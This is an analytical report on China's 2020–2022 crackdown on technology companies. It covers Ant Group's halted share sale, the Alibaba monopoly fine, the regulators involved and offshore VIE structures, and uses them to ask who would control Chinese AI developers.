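# China's 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology platforms and what it shows about control of AI companies

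## Who has power over a Chinese technology company?

Between late 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government ran a campaign against the country's largest internet companies. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba, two days before trading was to begin. They fined Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi more than a billion dollars each and wrote new rules on competition, data and algorithms. From the spring of 2022, with the economy slowing, senior officials began to promise support to the same companies. Alibaba and Tencent, another target, now train some of China's most capable AI models, so the campaign is a useful but imperfect guide to who would have final authority over such models.

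In the account below, the dates of the crackdown's first moves come from Mulrenan's *Tech companies and investors respond to China's regulatory crackdown* (2021). The Didi dates come from *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and from the South China Morning Post. Reuters' *TIMELINE-China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) covers the official change of tone.

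- Late October 2020: Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticises China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai.
- 3 November 2020: Regulators halt Ant's listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong.
- 24 December 2020: The competition regulator announces an investigation of Alibaba.
- April 2021: The same regulator fines Alibaba $2.75 billion.
- 30 June 2021: Didi lists in New York.
- 2 July 2021: The internet regulator opens a security review of Didi and stops it from signing up new users.
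- Late July 2021: Officials order more than two dozen technology companies to inspect themselves, as Bloomberg's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Its Technology Giants* reported.
- 16 March 2022: Vice-Premier Liu He calls for market-friendly policies, and battered Chinese shares rise.
- 29 April 2022: The Party's Politburo promises support for the "platform economy".
- 17 May 2022: Liu He backs stock market listings by technology companies.
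- 21 July 2022: The internet regulator fines Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).
- Early 2023: Didi takes new users again, as DigiChina noted.
- 7 July 2023: Regulators fine Ant almost $1 billion. In Fortune (2023) the central bank declares most of the key problems at Ant, Tencent and similar firms rectified, meaning that the companies have changed their practices under supervision.

Observers disagree about when the campaign ended. The journalist Lilian Zhang (2023), in *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*, dated the end to the last fine on Ant. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote a book on the subject, told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that it lasted about 18 months, until the government sent clear signals of easing in early 2022. The government fined Didi after those signals, so for some months it was reassuring the industry while punishing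 one of the industry's best-known companies.

### From Xi Jinping down to the agencies

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party as general secretary and the state as president, and the Party outranks the state. The Politburo, roughly two dozen of the Party's most senior officials, ranks below him and mostly sets policy direction. At a meeting Xi chaired on 29 April 2022, for example, it promised the platform economy support in general terms.

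The central commissions are top-level Party committees that rank between the Politburo and the ministries, and each sets policy for several ministries. Xi chairs many of them. When the Party upgraded its internet committee to a commission in 2018, Xi became its chair, and Li Keqiang, then premier and head of the government, served as one of two vice-chairs, according to DigiChina. The State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, ranks below the commissions and above most ministries and regulators.

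Outsiders can see both ends of this chain much better than the middle. Newspapers report Politburo slogans and regulators' fines, but as of August 2022 DigiChina knew of no public report of any meeting of the internet commission. Claims that Xi personally ordered a given penalty therefore tend to rest on inference or unnamed sources.

### What each agency may do

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law by investigating abuses of market power, reviewing mergers and issuing fines. For deals in strategic sectors such as energy and technology, it works with the state planner and the relevant ministries, while the State Council sets the direction of competition policy, according to Legal 500's *China Merger Control* (2025). SAMR's powers grew in 2022, when the national legislature amended the Anti-Monopoly Law. The law firm Davis Polk pointed to penalties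 for individuals responsible for violations and a tenfold rise in the maximum fine for breaking merger rules, to 5 million yuan (about $728,000). The *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) also rewrote Article 4 of the law, which now opens with the leadership of the Communist Party.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, under measures it issued jointly with the commerce ministry in December 2020. In its best-known decision, described in Mondaq's *First Public Blocking Of Foreign Acquisition On Economic Security Ground* (2026), the office published a one-line notice in April 2026 that blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The commerce ministry separately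 licenses exports of sensitive technology.

Three financial regulators also have power over technology companies: the central bank, the banking regulator and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which approves share listings. The central bank and the banking regulator can treat a technology company as a lender and require it to hold capital as lenders do. After its failed listing, Ant agreed to become a financial holding company with capital requirements similar to a bank's, Bloomberg reported.

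The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, belongs to both the Party and the state. It began in 2011 as a State Council office for online content, with roots in the Party's propaganda system. In 2014 it merged with the office of the Party's new internet committee. When that committee became a commission in 2018, a State Council notice described the CAC and the commission's office as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it under the Party's Central Committee. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) also marks the two bodies as the same. The same staff therefore probably issues rules and fines in the state's name and, in the Party's name, serves a commission that Xi chairs. In 2022, official biographies of the CAC's director introduced him first as a deputy head of the propaganda department, then as head of the commission's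 office, and then as head of the CAC.

Laws on cybersecurity (2016), data security (2021) and personal information (2021) gave the CAC potential authority over almost any firm that does business online. It coordinates security reviews, regulates transfers of data abroad and punishes violations. Under the rules on cybersecurity review, the commission itself gives final approval, so at least one procedure is tied directly to a body that Xi chairs.

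A company has few ways to challenge a decision by the CAC. DigiChina found that the CAC's website offered only a channel for complaints about breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for letters to the director. It found no lawsuit against the central CAC. The evidence from local cases is mixed. A 2019 judgment held that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ that a citizen could sue, but the Shanghai counterpart appeared as a defendant in 2020 and apparently did not contest that status.

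### The offshore holding structure

Chinese law keeps foreign owners out of certain industries, including parts of the internet business, but much of the money founders wanted was foreign. From the early 2000s many of them used a workaround, the variable interest entity, or VIE. The founders register a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands, and that company sells shares to the public. Inside China a separate company with Chinese owners, the VIE, holds the licences. The holding company owns no part of the VIE but has contracts with it, and accounting rules allow it to report the VIE's results as its own. In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Investor Protection*, Gensler (2021), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried that average investors might not realise they held stock in a shell company.

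In its annual report, Alibaba (2026) describes its contracts with its variable interest entities (VIEs) and their owners. An Alibaba subsidiary lends money to a VIE's Chinese owners, who pledge their equity to the subsidiary, sign over their voting rights and grant it options to replace their capital with its own. The VIE then pays the subsidiary substantially all of its profit as a service fee. The ultimate owners of some VIEs, including Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., are four individuals from Alibaba's partnership or management.

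The major VIEs brought in about 12% of Alibaba's revenue in the year to March 2026, or about 120 billion of 1,024 billion yuan. They matter more to the company than that share suggests, because they hold licences that the rest of the business needs. Alibaba warns investors that no court has tested its contracts with the VIEs. If Beijing decided that the contracts broke the rules on foreign investment, Alibaba might have to give up its interests in the VIEs, and its shares could become worthless.

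Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li argue that Beijing deliberately leaves the legality of the variable interest entity (VIE) structure unsettled, because it wants to protect national security but also wants Chinese companies to raise money overseas (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure*, 2026). They add less flattering reasons, such as rivalry among agencies and the profit officials make from the uncertainty. But they think commentators exaggerate when they say investors have no legal protection at all.

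A general ruling against the contracts would be an extreme step, and probably a poor way to target a single firm, because it would hit much of the industry at once. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as registered in the Cayman Islands. The more ordinary effect is that a company that relies on the contracts has a reason to keep officials content even when nobody has threatened it.

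Foreign listings also left companies exposed to regulators. Until March 2023, Chinese companies with overseas holding structures did not need Beijing's approval to raise capital abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China*. Didi therefore needed no approval for its June 2021 share sale, but the CAC opened a review of the company two days later.

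The CSRC has since closed that gap. In November 2026, unnamed sources said new guidance to law firms requires companies that set up an offshore structure after the 2023 rules to move their legal home to China before listing abroad. StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer, had already started to unwind its Cayman structure that spring, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). As the rules become less ambiguous, the newest firms are losing access to money that Beijing has not approved.

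### Three possible answers, and three kinds of control

The simplest answer to who controls these companies is Xi. He chairs the commission with final approval over cybersecurity reviews, and he chaired the meeting that promised the platforms relief. Regulators also take their cues from the top. Angela Huyue Zhang starts from this fact in her "dynamic pyramid" model, which treats Chinese regulation as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. But she told Hendrix that information gets lost or distorted on its way up, so leaders learn late what their policies have done. They can still reverse a policy, though they are hardly running the companies.

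Another answer is the regulators. The Didi case is good evidence that they can act on their own initiative, because the CAC began reviewing the company's foreign listing before it proposed a rule requiring such reviews. DigiChina doubted that the agency had clear legal authority for the review, and the CAC published the draft rule eight days after the review began. Zhang would reply that this initiative depends on signals from above, since regulators do very little while those signals are unclear and go too far once they are clear.

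The remaining candidates are the companies themselves, which employ the engineers, know what their systems do, and sometimes win arguments. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that set a standard of truth and accuracy developers could not realistically meet, and the final version in July was milder. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credits the change to scholars who published objections and companies, especially Baidu, that lobbied quietly. It also describes a weak economy and a leadership alarmed by ChatGPT, so Beijing may have wanted softer rules anyway. Lobbying did not spare Alibaba, which by Zhang's account lost over 75% of its market value during the crackdown.

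Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which covers several different abilities. Veto power is the ability to stop or punish something a business does, as a health inspector can by closing a restaurant's kitchen. Steering power is the ability to shape what the owner chooses to do. A bank has it when it will lend for a family dining room but not for a bar, and a government can have it through money, permits, chips or the expectation of punishment. Operating control is the day-to-day power to decide what the business makes, how people use its products and who may use them. A restaurant manager has it when she writes the menu and decides who gets a table. Veto power doesn't bring operating control with it, since an inspector who can close a restaurant may not be able to run one.

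The order that removed Didi's app from Chinese app stores was also a veto. The Cyberspace Administration of China could issue it without knowing how to match riders with drivers. Blocking an AI model's release likewise differs from deciding what the model does and for whom.

Veto, steering and operating control overlap. A regulator that uses its veto often enough ends up steering companies, because they drop plans before anyone objects, and plans dropped in private leave no public trace. Steering can also become operating control. *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) cites a 2021 Financial Times report that regulators had told Ant's payment service, Alipay, to spin off its micro-loan business and hand the customer data behind its lending decisions to a new, partly state-owned venture. Such an order transfers part of a company's operations to others, which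 brings the state much closer to operating control than any fine does.

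## Who stopped Ant Group's share sale?

The Shanghai Stock Exchange formally halted Ant Group's share sale on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was to begin, telling Ant that it might no longer meet the conditions for listing. Hardly anyone believed the exchange had decided on its own to halt what would have been the largest share sale in history. Unnamed Chinese officials soon told reporters that Xi Jinping had ordered the halt himself. A few months later, unnamed officials also said that investigators had found politically connected investors hidden among Ant's shareholders. Financial regulators had worried about Ant's lending for years. The most likely explanation is that the regulators had most of their rules ready and the leadership gave them permission to act, but nobody has reliably reported who first suggested halting the sale.

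### A lender that used other people's money

By 2020 Ant Group's payment app, Alipay, had more than a billion users, but the company's biggest business was lending. Lending brought in 28.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, or 39.4% of revenue, according to TechNode (2020). In a letter at the front of the Hong Kong prospectus, Ant's chairman told investors that Ant was "not a financial institution" but a technology company that helped banks serve customers. The distinction was worth a lot of money because technology companies, unlike banks, don't have to hold capital against their loans.

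Ant had two main consumer loan products. Huabei worked like a credit card and charged no interest for up to 40 days, while Jiebei offered cash loans. Neither required collateral, and Asharq Al-Awsat put the usual maximum interest rate at 0.04% a day, or roughly 15% a year.

Suppose a shopper borrows 1,000 yuan through Jiebei. Ant uses her payment history to decide whether she is a good risk and how much she may borrow. A partner bank then supplies most or all of the money, and Ant takes a fee. If she fails to repay, the bank bears the loss on its share, because Ant gives no guarantee. Ant could also make loans itself and sell them to investors as securities, which similarly moved the risk off its books.

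This arrangement worried regulators because Ant earned more as it arranged more loans and lost little when borrowers defaulted. Ant may still have chosen borrowers well, since it had data that small provincial banks lacked, and banks could have stopped funding its loans if they went bad. But if Ant's models had misjudged borrowers in a recession, about 100 banks would have discovered the mistake at the same time.

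At the end of June 2020, consumers owed 1,732 billion yuan and small businesses 422 billion yuan on loans arranged through Ant's platform, according to CASH Financial Services Group's *IPO Report* (2020), a broker's summary of the prospectus. About 98% of this total of roughly 2.15 trillion yuan had been funded by Ant's partners or sold to investors as securities. The remaining 2% or so, about 43 billion yuan, was on Ant's own books.

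On 2 November 2020 the banking regulator and the central bank published draft rules that would have required online micro-lenders to put up at least 30% of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. Thirty per cent of the 2.15 trillion yuan of loans arranged through Ant is about 646 billion yuan, or fifteen times what Ant held. Ant would have needed at most that much, because the rule would not have covered loans that a bank funded entirely, or loans from Mybank, the online bank affiliated with Ant. Ant could also have arranged fewer loans.

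Another article of the draft would have made the 30% share expensive by limiting how much a micro-lender could borrow. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explained in *七“严”绝“剧”*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that a micro-lender could borrow no more than its own net assets through bank and shareholder loans, and no more than four times its net assets through bonds and securitised loans. It could therefore borrow at most five yuan for each yuan of its own capital, and so lend at most six. At that ratio, 646 billion yuan of loans would have needed about 108 billion yuan of capital, nearly all that Ant expected to raise from the Hong Kong half of its share sale (HK$132 billion, or about 114 billion yuan at the time).

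The draft applied to online micro-lenders generally, not just Ant. China had about 250 of them, and the draft would have confined nearly all to their home provinces. A company that wanted to lend nationwide would have needed special permission and 5 billion yuan of paid-in capital. Existing lenders would have had between one and three years to comply, so Ant would not have had to meet the full cost at once. Wan and colleagues also noted that the banking regulator had already set the limits on borrowing in a notice that September. Still, investors had been about to pay HK$80 a share, or 124 times Ant's 2019 earnings, for a company whose most profitable business might soon need far more capital.

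### Twelve days in the autumn of 2020

Ma, who controlled Ant, spoke at a financial summit in Shanghai on 24 October. Ant had set its share price the night before. People close to Ma knew what tone he planned to take and suggested that he soften it, because some of the country's most senior financial regulators would attend. He refused, according to sources who spoke to Reuters (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020, *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO*).

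In the unofficial translation by the blog Interconnected, Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a "seniors club". He argued that they treated the illnesses of old financial systems, while China's problem was that it hardly had a financial system. He told regulators that nobody can manage an airport the way they manage a railway station. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they relied on collateral, and he wanted lending to be based on data about borrowers instead, which was Ant's business.

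Ma also cited Xi twice with approval and presented his own argument as what Xi had meant, so he probably did not think he was attacking Xi. A senior regulatory source told Zhai and colleagues that Ma believed he could challenge the financial establishment and still keep the central leadership's support.

Criticism came quickly, some of it from outside the government. On Monday 26 October the financial news outlet Caixin Global published a critical analysis, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). On Tuesday Ant published its Hong Kong prospectus and began taking orders from the public. Two investors recalled that Ant's executives did not mention possible rule changes in their two main calls with global investors that week.

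According to the Reuters sources, several senior regulators were furious. State agencies began writing reports on Ant, including one that described how Huabei had drawn young people and the poor into debt. The State Council's general office compiled a report on public reactions to the speech and sent it to Xi and other senior leaders, who then asked for a thorough investigation of Ant's business. Officials including Liu He, the vice-premier who advised Xi on the economy, sent written instructions to regulators, who hurried to publish the draft lending rules.

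The central bank and the banking regulator released the draft on Monday 2 November. *Online small lending to face scrutiny* (Jiang, 2020) describes its aim as preventing risks and promoting healthy development of the business. The same day, Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu met jointly with the central bank, the banking regulator, the securities regulator (CSRC) and the foreign exchange regulator. China Daily had no details of the conversation, but the Reuters sources said regulators told the three men to expect tougher scrutiny of Ant's capital and borrowing.

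On Tuesday 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* (2020) gave Monday's meeting and a change in the regulatory environment that Ant had reported as the reasons. The decision cited Article 26 of the rules for registering share sales on the exchange's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and Article 60 of the exchange's own rules for reviewing listings. Ant then froze the Hong Kong half of the sale.

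The legal argument is reasonable, because a company whose business model may be about to change should tell investors before it takes their money. But government agencies had created both grounds for the suspension a day earlier, and the CSRC, which oversees the exchange, had attended the meeting. On Wednesday the CSRC described the suspension as lawful and the exchange's own decision, and said it supported the decision, according to *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi, 2020).

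On Thursday 5 November, the day trading was due to start, Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai offering and promised refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) attributes that step to Ant and the underwriters. These statements name no political leader, so the case that Xi gave the order rests entirely on leaks.

### What the unnamed officials could have known

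Zhai and colleagues interviewed about a dozen officials, company executives and investors for their Reuters report of 5 November. Half of them called the speech the trigger for a major escalation. Two described the written instructions from Liu He and others, and three said that top leaders' involvement eventually led to the halt. A regulator could know first-hand that such instructions had arrived, and an Ant executive could know what regulators said on 2 November, but neither would normally know what Xi had said to his advisers. The sources did not claim that he had ordered the halt.

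A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale. Reuters relayed the report but got no response from Ant and could not reach the State Council's information office.

According to *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*, Na's Korean summary of the story, the Journal reported that it was unclear whether Xi or another official had first proposed suspending the sale. Na also described the order as an instruction to investigate Ant, which effectively told regulators to stop the listing. If that is accurate, Xi may have demanded action and left the method to others, or he may have approved a halt that someone else had proposed. The leaks don't establish whether he did either of these or directly ordered the sale cancelled. They are also weak evidence of his mood. The Journal's sources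 said that he was enraged after reading the speech, but few people see a leader read a document, and officials who want to explain a decision have reason to describe his reaction vividly.

In February 2021 the Journal published a different explanation. Officials and government advisers told the paper that, in the weeks before the planned listing, a central-government investigation had found that Ant's prospectus obscured who was behind some of its shareholders. SinoInsider's *In Jack Ma's Ant IPO, Political and Economic Problems Intertwine for Xi* (2021), a commentary from a firm strongly hostile to the Party, reproduced parts of the story. One of the investors was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Another was an investment group under the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, a former member of the Party's top committee. Both families belonged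 to political networks that Xi had reason to distrust, and the listing would have made these investors a great deal of money.

The sources for this story claimed direct knowledge of the investigation, so they could have known what investigators found, but they may have been guessing that the findings were why the sale was stopped. Boyu's stake was already known, since the firm had played a key part in Ant's 2018 fundraising, though Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* suggested that Jia's son-in-law would be news to most readers. PYMNTS reported Ant's reply that it had "fully disclosed" its ownership in the prospectus and in public registers.

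The motive behind the story is also uncertain. Euromoney judged it well sourced but suspected spin from financial officials, and a banker told the magazine that the officials wanted to present their work as consistent with Xi's political aims. SinoInsider guessed that the leak came from Jiang's side, to embarrass Xi. Both guesses are plausible, but no evidence was given for either. One story, published three months after the sale was stopped, is not enough to treat the hidden shareholders as the main cause.

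### Did the regulators need Xi?

The best evidence that regulators had their own reasons comes from documents that predate the speech. On 23 July 2020, a central bank meeting approved rules for financial holding companies, which are groups that control several kinds of financial firm. According to the People's Bank of China (2020), the Party's central leadership and the State Council agreed to the rules, and they took effect on 1 November, the day before Ma's summons. In late September, Fan Yifei, a deputy governor of the central bank, warned that internet companies were mixing payments with lending in ways that supervisors could hardly trace.

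Even the 30% requirement seems to have circulated before Ma spoke. Lufax, another Chinese online finance company, raised $2.4 billion in New York in October. Two investors who attended its roadshow told Zhai and colleagues that the company had described a requirement for leading online micro-lenders to fund about 20% to 30% of joint loans. Two other people said leading companies, including Ant, knew details of the draft weeks before it came out. Ant denied this.

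So Ma's speech did not create the policy. The July and September rules, and Lufax, are hard to explain if Xi simply lost his temper and told regulators to find a pretext. Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, also doubted the popular view that thin-skinned leaders had simply put a billionaire in his place.

But the timing is hard to explain if regulators were calmly applying their rules. Ant had filed for its listing in late August, and officials let the process run until it had priced the shares and taken the orders. If they had acted only out of concern about lending, they could have published the draft in September, and Ant could have lowered its price. Euromoney raised this objection and saw uncertainty, even panic, in the timing. The Reuters sources recalled that regulators learned the scale of Ant's lending only from the August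 filings and were surprised by it. That may explain a delay of some weeks, but probably not a halt two days before the listing.

Ant's earlier history also suggests that regulators needed support from above. About five years before the listing, the central bank tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth management business. According to the Reuters sources, Ma bypassed it and lobbied the central government, and the central bank dropped its plans. Ant's spokeswoman denied that he had bypassed the regulators. If the story is true, central bank officials had good reason not to block the country's most prominent company alone. In Na's summary, Eswar Prasad, an economist who once headed the International Monetary Fund's China division, told the Journal that Ant had become too influential for individual agencies to rein in.

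The three explanations are therefore more compatible than the headlines suggest. Worry about financial risk explains what the rules required, and a decision by the leadership explains the timing. The investigation of shareholders may have given the leadership another reason to act, or removed a reason to hesitate. The accounts conflict over what would have happened if Ma had not spoken on 24 October. If the regulators' worries were enough, Ant would have faced the same rules, but perhaps after listing, at the expense of people who had just bought its shares. If investigators had already found the hidden shareholders and alarmed Xi, the speech hardly mattered. On the present evidence, the speech probably led the authorities to stop the listing, but Ant would have had to change its lending business anyway.

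Xi probably at least approved the halt. According to Reuters, reports about Ma went up to Xi and instructions came back down from Liu He, and sources for a different newspaper said that the decision was Xi's. A vice-premier would also be unlikely to let regulators cancel a $37 billion sale without the leader's consent. That last point is an inference from how Chinese politics generally works and would apply to almost any decision of this size, so it is weak evidence about whether Xi started the process.

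Ma had lost his political access. Dawn's *Jack Ma, Trump and Xi* (2021) reports, citing sources, that in the weeks after the halt he asked to see at least two people in Xi's inner circle, and both refused. He later wrote to Xi and offered to devote the rest of his life to rural education. A government source said that Xi spoke about the letter at a meeting of senior leaders in May 2021.

### What the state did with Ant afterwards

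Although one letter was enough to stop Ant's share sale, changing its business took more than two years, and financial regulators did most of that work. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023) records that they announced conditions for Ant's "rectification" in late December 2020. By February 2021, Ant had agreed to become a financial holding company, which put it under rules that the central bank had approved the previous July.

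The November draft stalled, and China Justice Observer's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020) lists it as not in force. The regulator got much of what it wanted through the banks instead. Around February 2021 it told them that their partners in online lending must fund at least 30% of each joint loan, according to Tan in *互联网贷款监管加码,将结清跨地经营存量,严禁关键环节外包*. Banks also had to do their own core risk checks rather than leave them to the partner. Because the regulator already supervised the banks that supplied Ant's money, these rules affected Ant regardless of how it described itself.

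Ant's new consumer lender, Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, was established in June 2021 and took over Huabei and Jiebei. Ant owns 50% of it, according to Caixin Global (2025), and it holds its own capital. Ivy Yang, a former public relations adviser at Ant, told Shi Weijun, who writes for the Chinese business school CKGSB, that the restructuring dismantled a loop between payments, lending and wealth management. That loop had let Ant lend with the reach of a bank while earning a technology company's margins.

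Regulators had decided which company could make the loans and how much money it had to put behind them. But they left Ant's managers to run Alipay within those limits, and Ant kept half of the new lender.

Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when the company announced a change in voting rights that would leave no shareholder in control, alone or together with others. This arrangement addressed an old worry about one man's power over a payment system that a billion people used. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials demanded the change or Ma offered it, and after two years of supervision there may have been little difference.

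Ant's fine in July 2023, 7.12 billion yuan or almost $1 billion, was equal to about half a per cent of the value the company had lost. Shi Weijun reported that Ant's valuation fell from an estimated $280 billion before the cancelled listing to about $79 billion in a share buyback in 2023. The restructuring did not cause the whole fall, since investors had also become more pessimistic about Chinese technology companies in general. Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, paid a separate competition fine during the same period.

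Ant has been slow to attempt another listing. Stock exchanges make a company wait to list after its control changes, and by May 2025 Ant had passed the waiting period in Hong Kong, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Its overseas business may list first. In July 2026 the Singapore-based Ant International raised about $1.2 billion from investors including Alibaba and Ant itself, ahead of a possible Hong Kong listing, according to Caixin Global (2026).

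## How did the monopoly case against Alibaba work?

On 10 April 2021 SAMR, the competition regulator, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants choose between its shopping sites and its competitors'. SAMR had opened the investigation on 24 December 2020, seven weeks after Ant's share sale collapsed. It documented the conduct well, and most of its legal reasoning holds up. But by SAMR's account Alibaba had behaved this way since 2015, and until late 2020 the agency had done little about it except issue warnings, so the strength of the legal case doesn't explain its timing.

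### "Choose one of two"

Alibaba's two main shopping sites in China are Taobao, which is full of small sellers, and Tmall, where brands run their own shops. Merchants generally like to sell on several platforms, because each attracts different customers. Alibaba wanted the best merchants for itself, and people in the industry called its demand that they sell only on its sites "choose one of two".

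SAMR's decision of 10 April 2021 describes how Alibaba demanded exclusivity from merchants. Alibaba sorted merchants into seven tiers and focused the demand on the top three. Some of these merchants signed contracts agreeing to stay off competing platforms or out of competitors' sales events. More often, Alibaba's staff made the demand orally, for example by telling a brand to downgrade its flagship shop on another site or keep very little stock there. Around big sales such as Singles' Day on 11 November, they sent merchants screenshots of a competitor's promotion page as a hint to withdraw from it.

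Alibaba monitored competing sites with software. A merchant who disobeyed could lose its prominent place in a sale, or be put on a "grey list" that barred it from big promotions until Alibaba confirmed that it had complied. Alibaba also ranked some merchants' products lower in its search results, which SAMR described as a severe punishment. Most merchants on the grey list gave in. SAMR's evidence included interviews with merchants and competitors, and staff messages on DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app. But SAMR wrote of "some" merchants and gave no count, so outsiders can't tell how common the punishments were.

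Forced exclusivity was publicly known, and Alibaba had at least a year's warning that it was illegal. In June 2019 the appliance maker Galanz accused Tmall of removing its products from search results because Galanz would not leave Pinduoduo, a fast-growing competitor, according to TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021). Alibaba's head of public relations called forced exclusivity "a non-issue" that October. In November the market regulator told more than 20 e-commerce companies, at a forum in Alibaba's home city of Hangzhou, that the practice was illegal.

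### How SAMR proved dominance

Exclusive deals are common in business and usually harmless, because a merchant who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits them only when the company imposing them dominates its market and has no good reason to do so. To show that Alibaba was dominant, SAMR therefore had to define its market.

The market regulator, SAMR, defined the market as online retail platforms in China. It excluded physical shops, which mostly serve people nearby, and foreign websites, which involve customs duties and long waits for delivery. Alibaba argued for a narrower market that covered only businesses selling to consumers, not individuals selling to one another. This is a little surprising, since companies accused of dominance usually want the market defined as widely as possible. Alibaba was probably thinking of Taobao, which would have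 counted for much less in the narrower market. SAMR answered that a platform provides essentially the same service to both kinds of seller and can switch between them by changing its rules.

In the market SAMR chose, Alibaba's sites handled 61.83% of online retail sales by value in 2019 and earned 71.17% of the service revenue of the ten main platforms. Under Chinese law, a market share of one half is enough to presume dominance. SAMR also gave evidence on why merchants found it hard to leave. Alibaba set commissions through standard contracts and decided who appeared where in search results. It kept 98% of its shoppers from one year to the next, and merchants could not take their customer reviews and sales data to another site.

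SAMR also reported the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and the figure for 2019 was 5,350. The square of Alibaba's revenue share accounts for 5,065 of that, so the index mostly repeats the market share evidence. SAMR's index for 2015, 7,408, is exactly the square of Alibaba's share that year, so it includes nothing for competitors. That looks like a mistake, though correcting it would only have raised the figure.

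Alibaba replied that new competitors kept entering the market and growing quickly, and SAMR's numbers partly support this. In 2015, Alibaba's share was 76.21% of sales and 86.07% of revenue. SAMR called the shares "relatively stable", but *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, a close reading of the decision in the newsletter Pekingnology, pointed out that they generally fell each year. I don't think this decline defeats the finding of dominance, because a company with 62% of sales can still hurt a merchant badly, but it does weaken SAMR's claim that competitors put little pressure on Alibaba.

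Alibaba's other defence was that merchants signed voluntarily, in return for extra traffic and promotion, and that it had to protect its investment in them. The investment argument can be a good one, because shoppers may see a brand promoted on one platform and then buy it on another. SAMR answered that some merchants got nothing in return for obeying oral demands, and that Alibaba would have spent the money on traffic anyway to keep its platform running. The first answer is strong for the merchants who got nothing, but the second seems hasty, since general spending on traffic can still benefit one brand more than another.

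### Four per cent of 456 billion yuan

The law allowed a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's sales. SAMR used Alibaba's sales within China in 2019, the year before the investigation opened, which came to 455.712 billion yuan. It chose a rate of 4%:

455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

A fine at the 10% ceiling would have been 45.6 billion yuan, or about 4.6 billion for each percentage point. SAMR said it had weighed the nature, extent and duration of the conduct, and Alibaba's willingness to examine itself and correct the problem. It did not explain why these factors led to a fine of 4% rather than 3% or 6%.

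Xie's *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision* compares the fine with the previous record in China, the 6.088 billion yuan that the American chipmaker Qualcomm paid in 2015. Alibaba's fine was three times as large. Qualcomm paid at a rate of 8%. The packaging company Tetra Pak paid 7%, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-Breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021). At Qualcomm's rate, Alibaba would have paid 36.5 billion yuan, so by that standard SAMR was fairly lenient. The fine was also less than half a per cent of Alibaba's market value in December 2020, which was 4.12 trillion yuan, and Alibaba's executives told investors to expect no material impact.

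### Sixteen instructions and three years of reports

Along with the fine, SAMR published an "administrative guidance" document with 16 points. Slaughter and May noted that no previous Chinese competition fine had come with a published letter of this kind. Some points, such as running compliance training for staff, followed directly from the case. SAMR also went well beyond the case by telling Alibaba to make its search algorithms "objective and neutral", to charge merchants fair fees, and to open its data and payment systems so that competing platforms could work with them. Alibaba had to submit a plan by the end of April and then a report on its own compliance each December for three years.

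The order to stop forcing merchants to choose between platforms was a use of veto power, while the guidance is better described as steering. SAMR could demand neutral search results, but Alibaba's engineers still wrote the algorithm, and the guidance did not give the agency the skills and access it needed to judge whether they had complied. The guidance was also vague enough that officials could probably have found a breach whenever they wanted one, which gave Alibaba reason to be careful about much more than exclusive contracts.

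SAMR closed the process on 30 August 2024 and said that Alibaba had "fully ceased" its monopolistic practices, according to the state media report *Alibaba has stopped monopolistic practices, regulator says* (Cheng, 2024). *Alibaba Wins Beijing's Approval, Ending Years-Long Scrutiny* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by Caixin Global, interprets the announcement as a sign that Beijing wanted to show support for internet companies. SAMR did not publish Alibaba's three reports with the announcement, so outsiders largely cannot verify the result.

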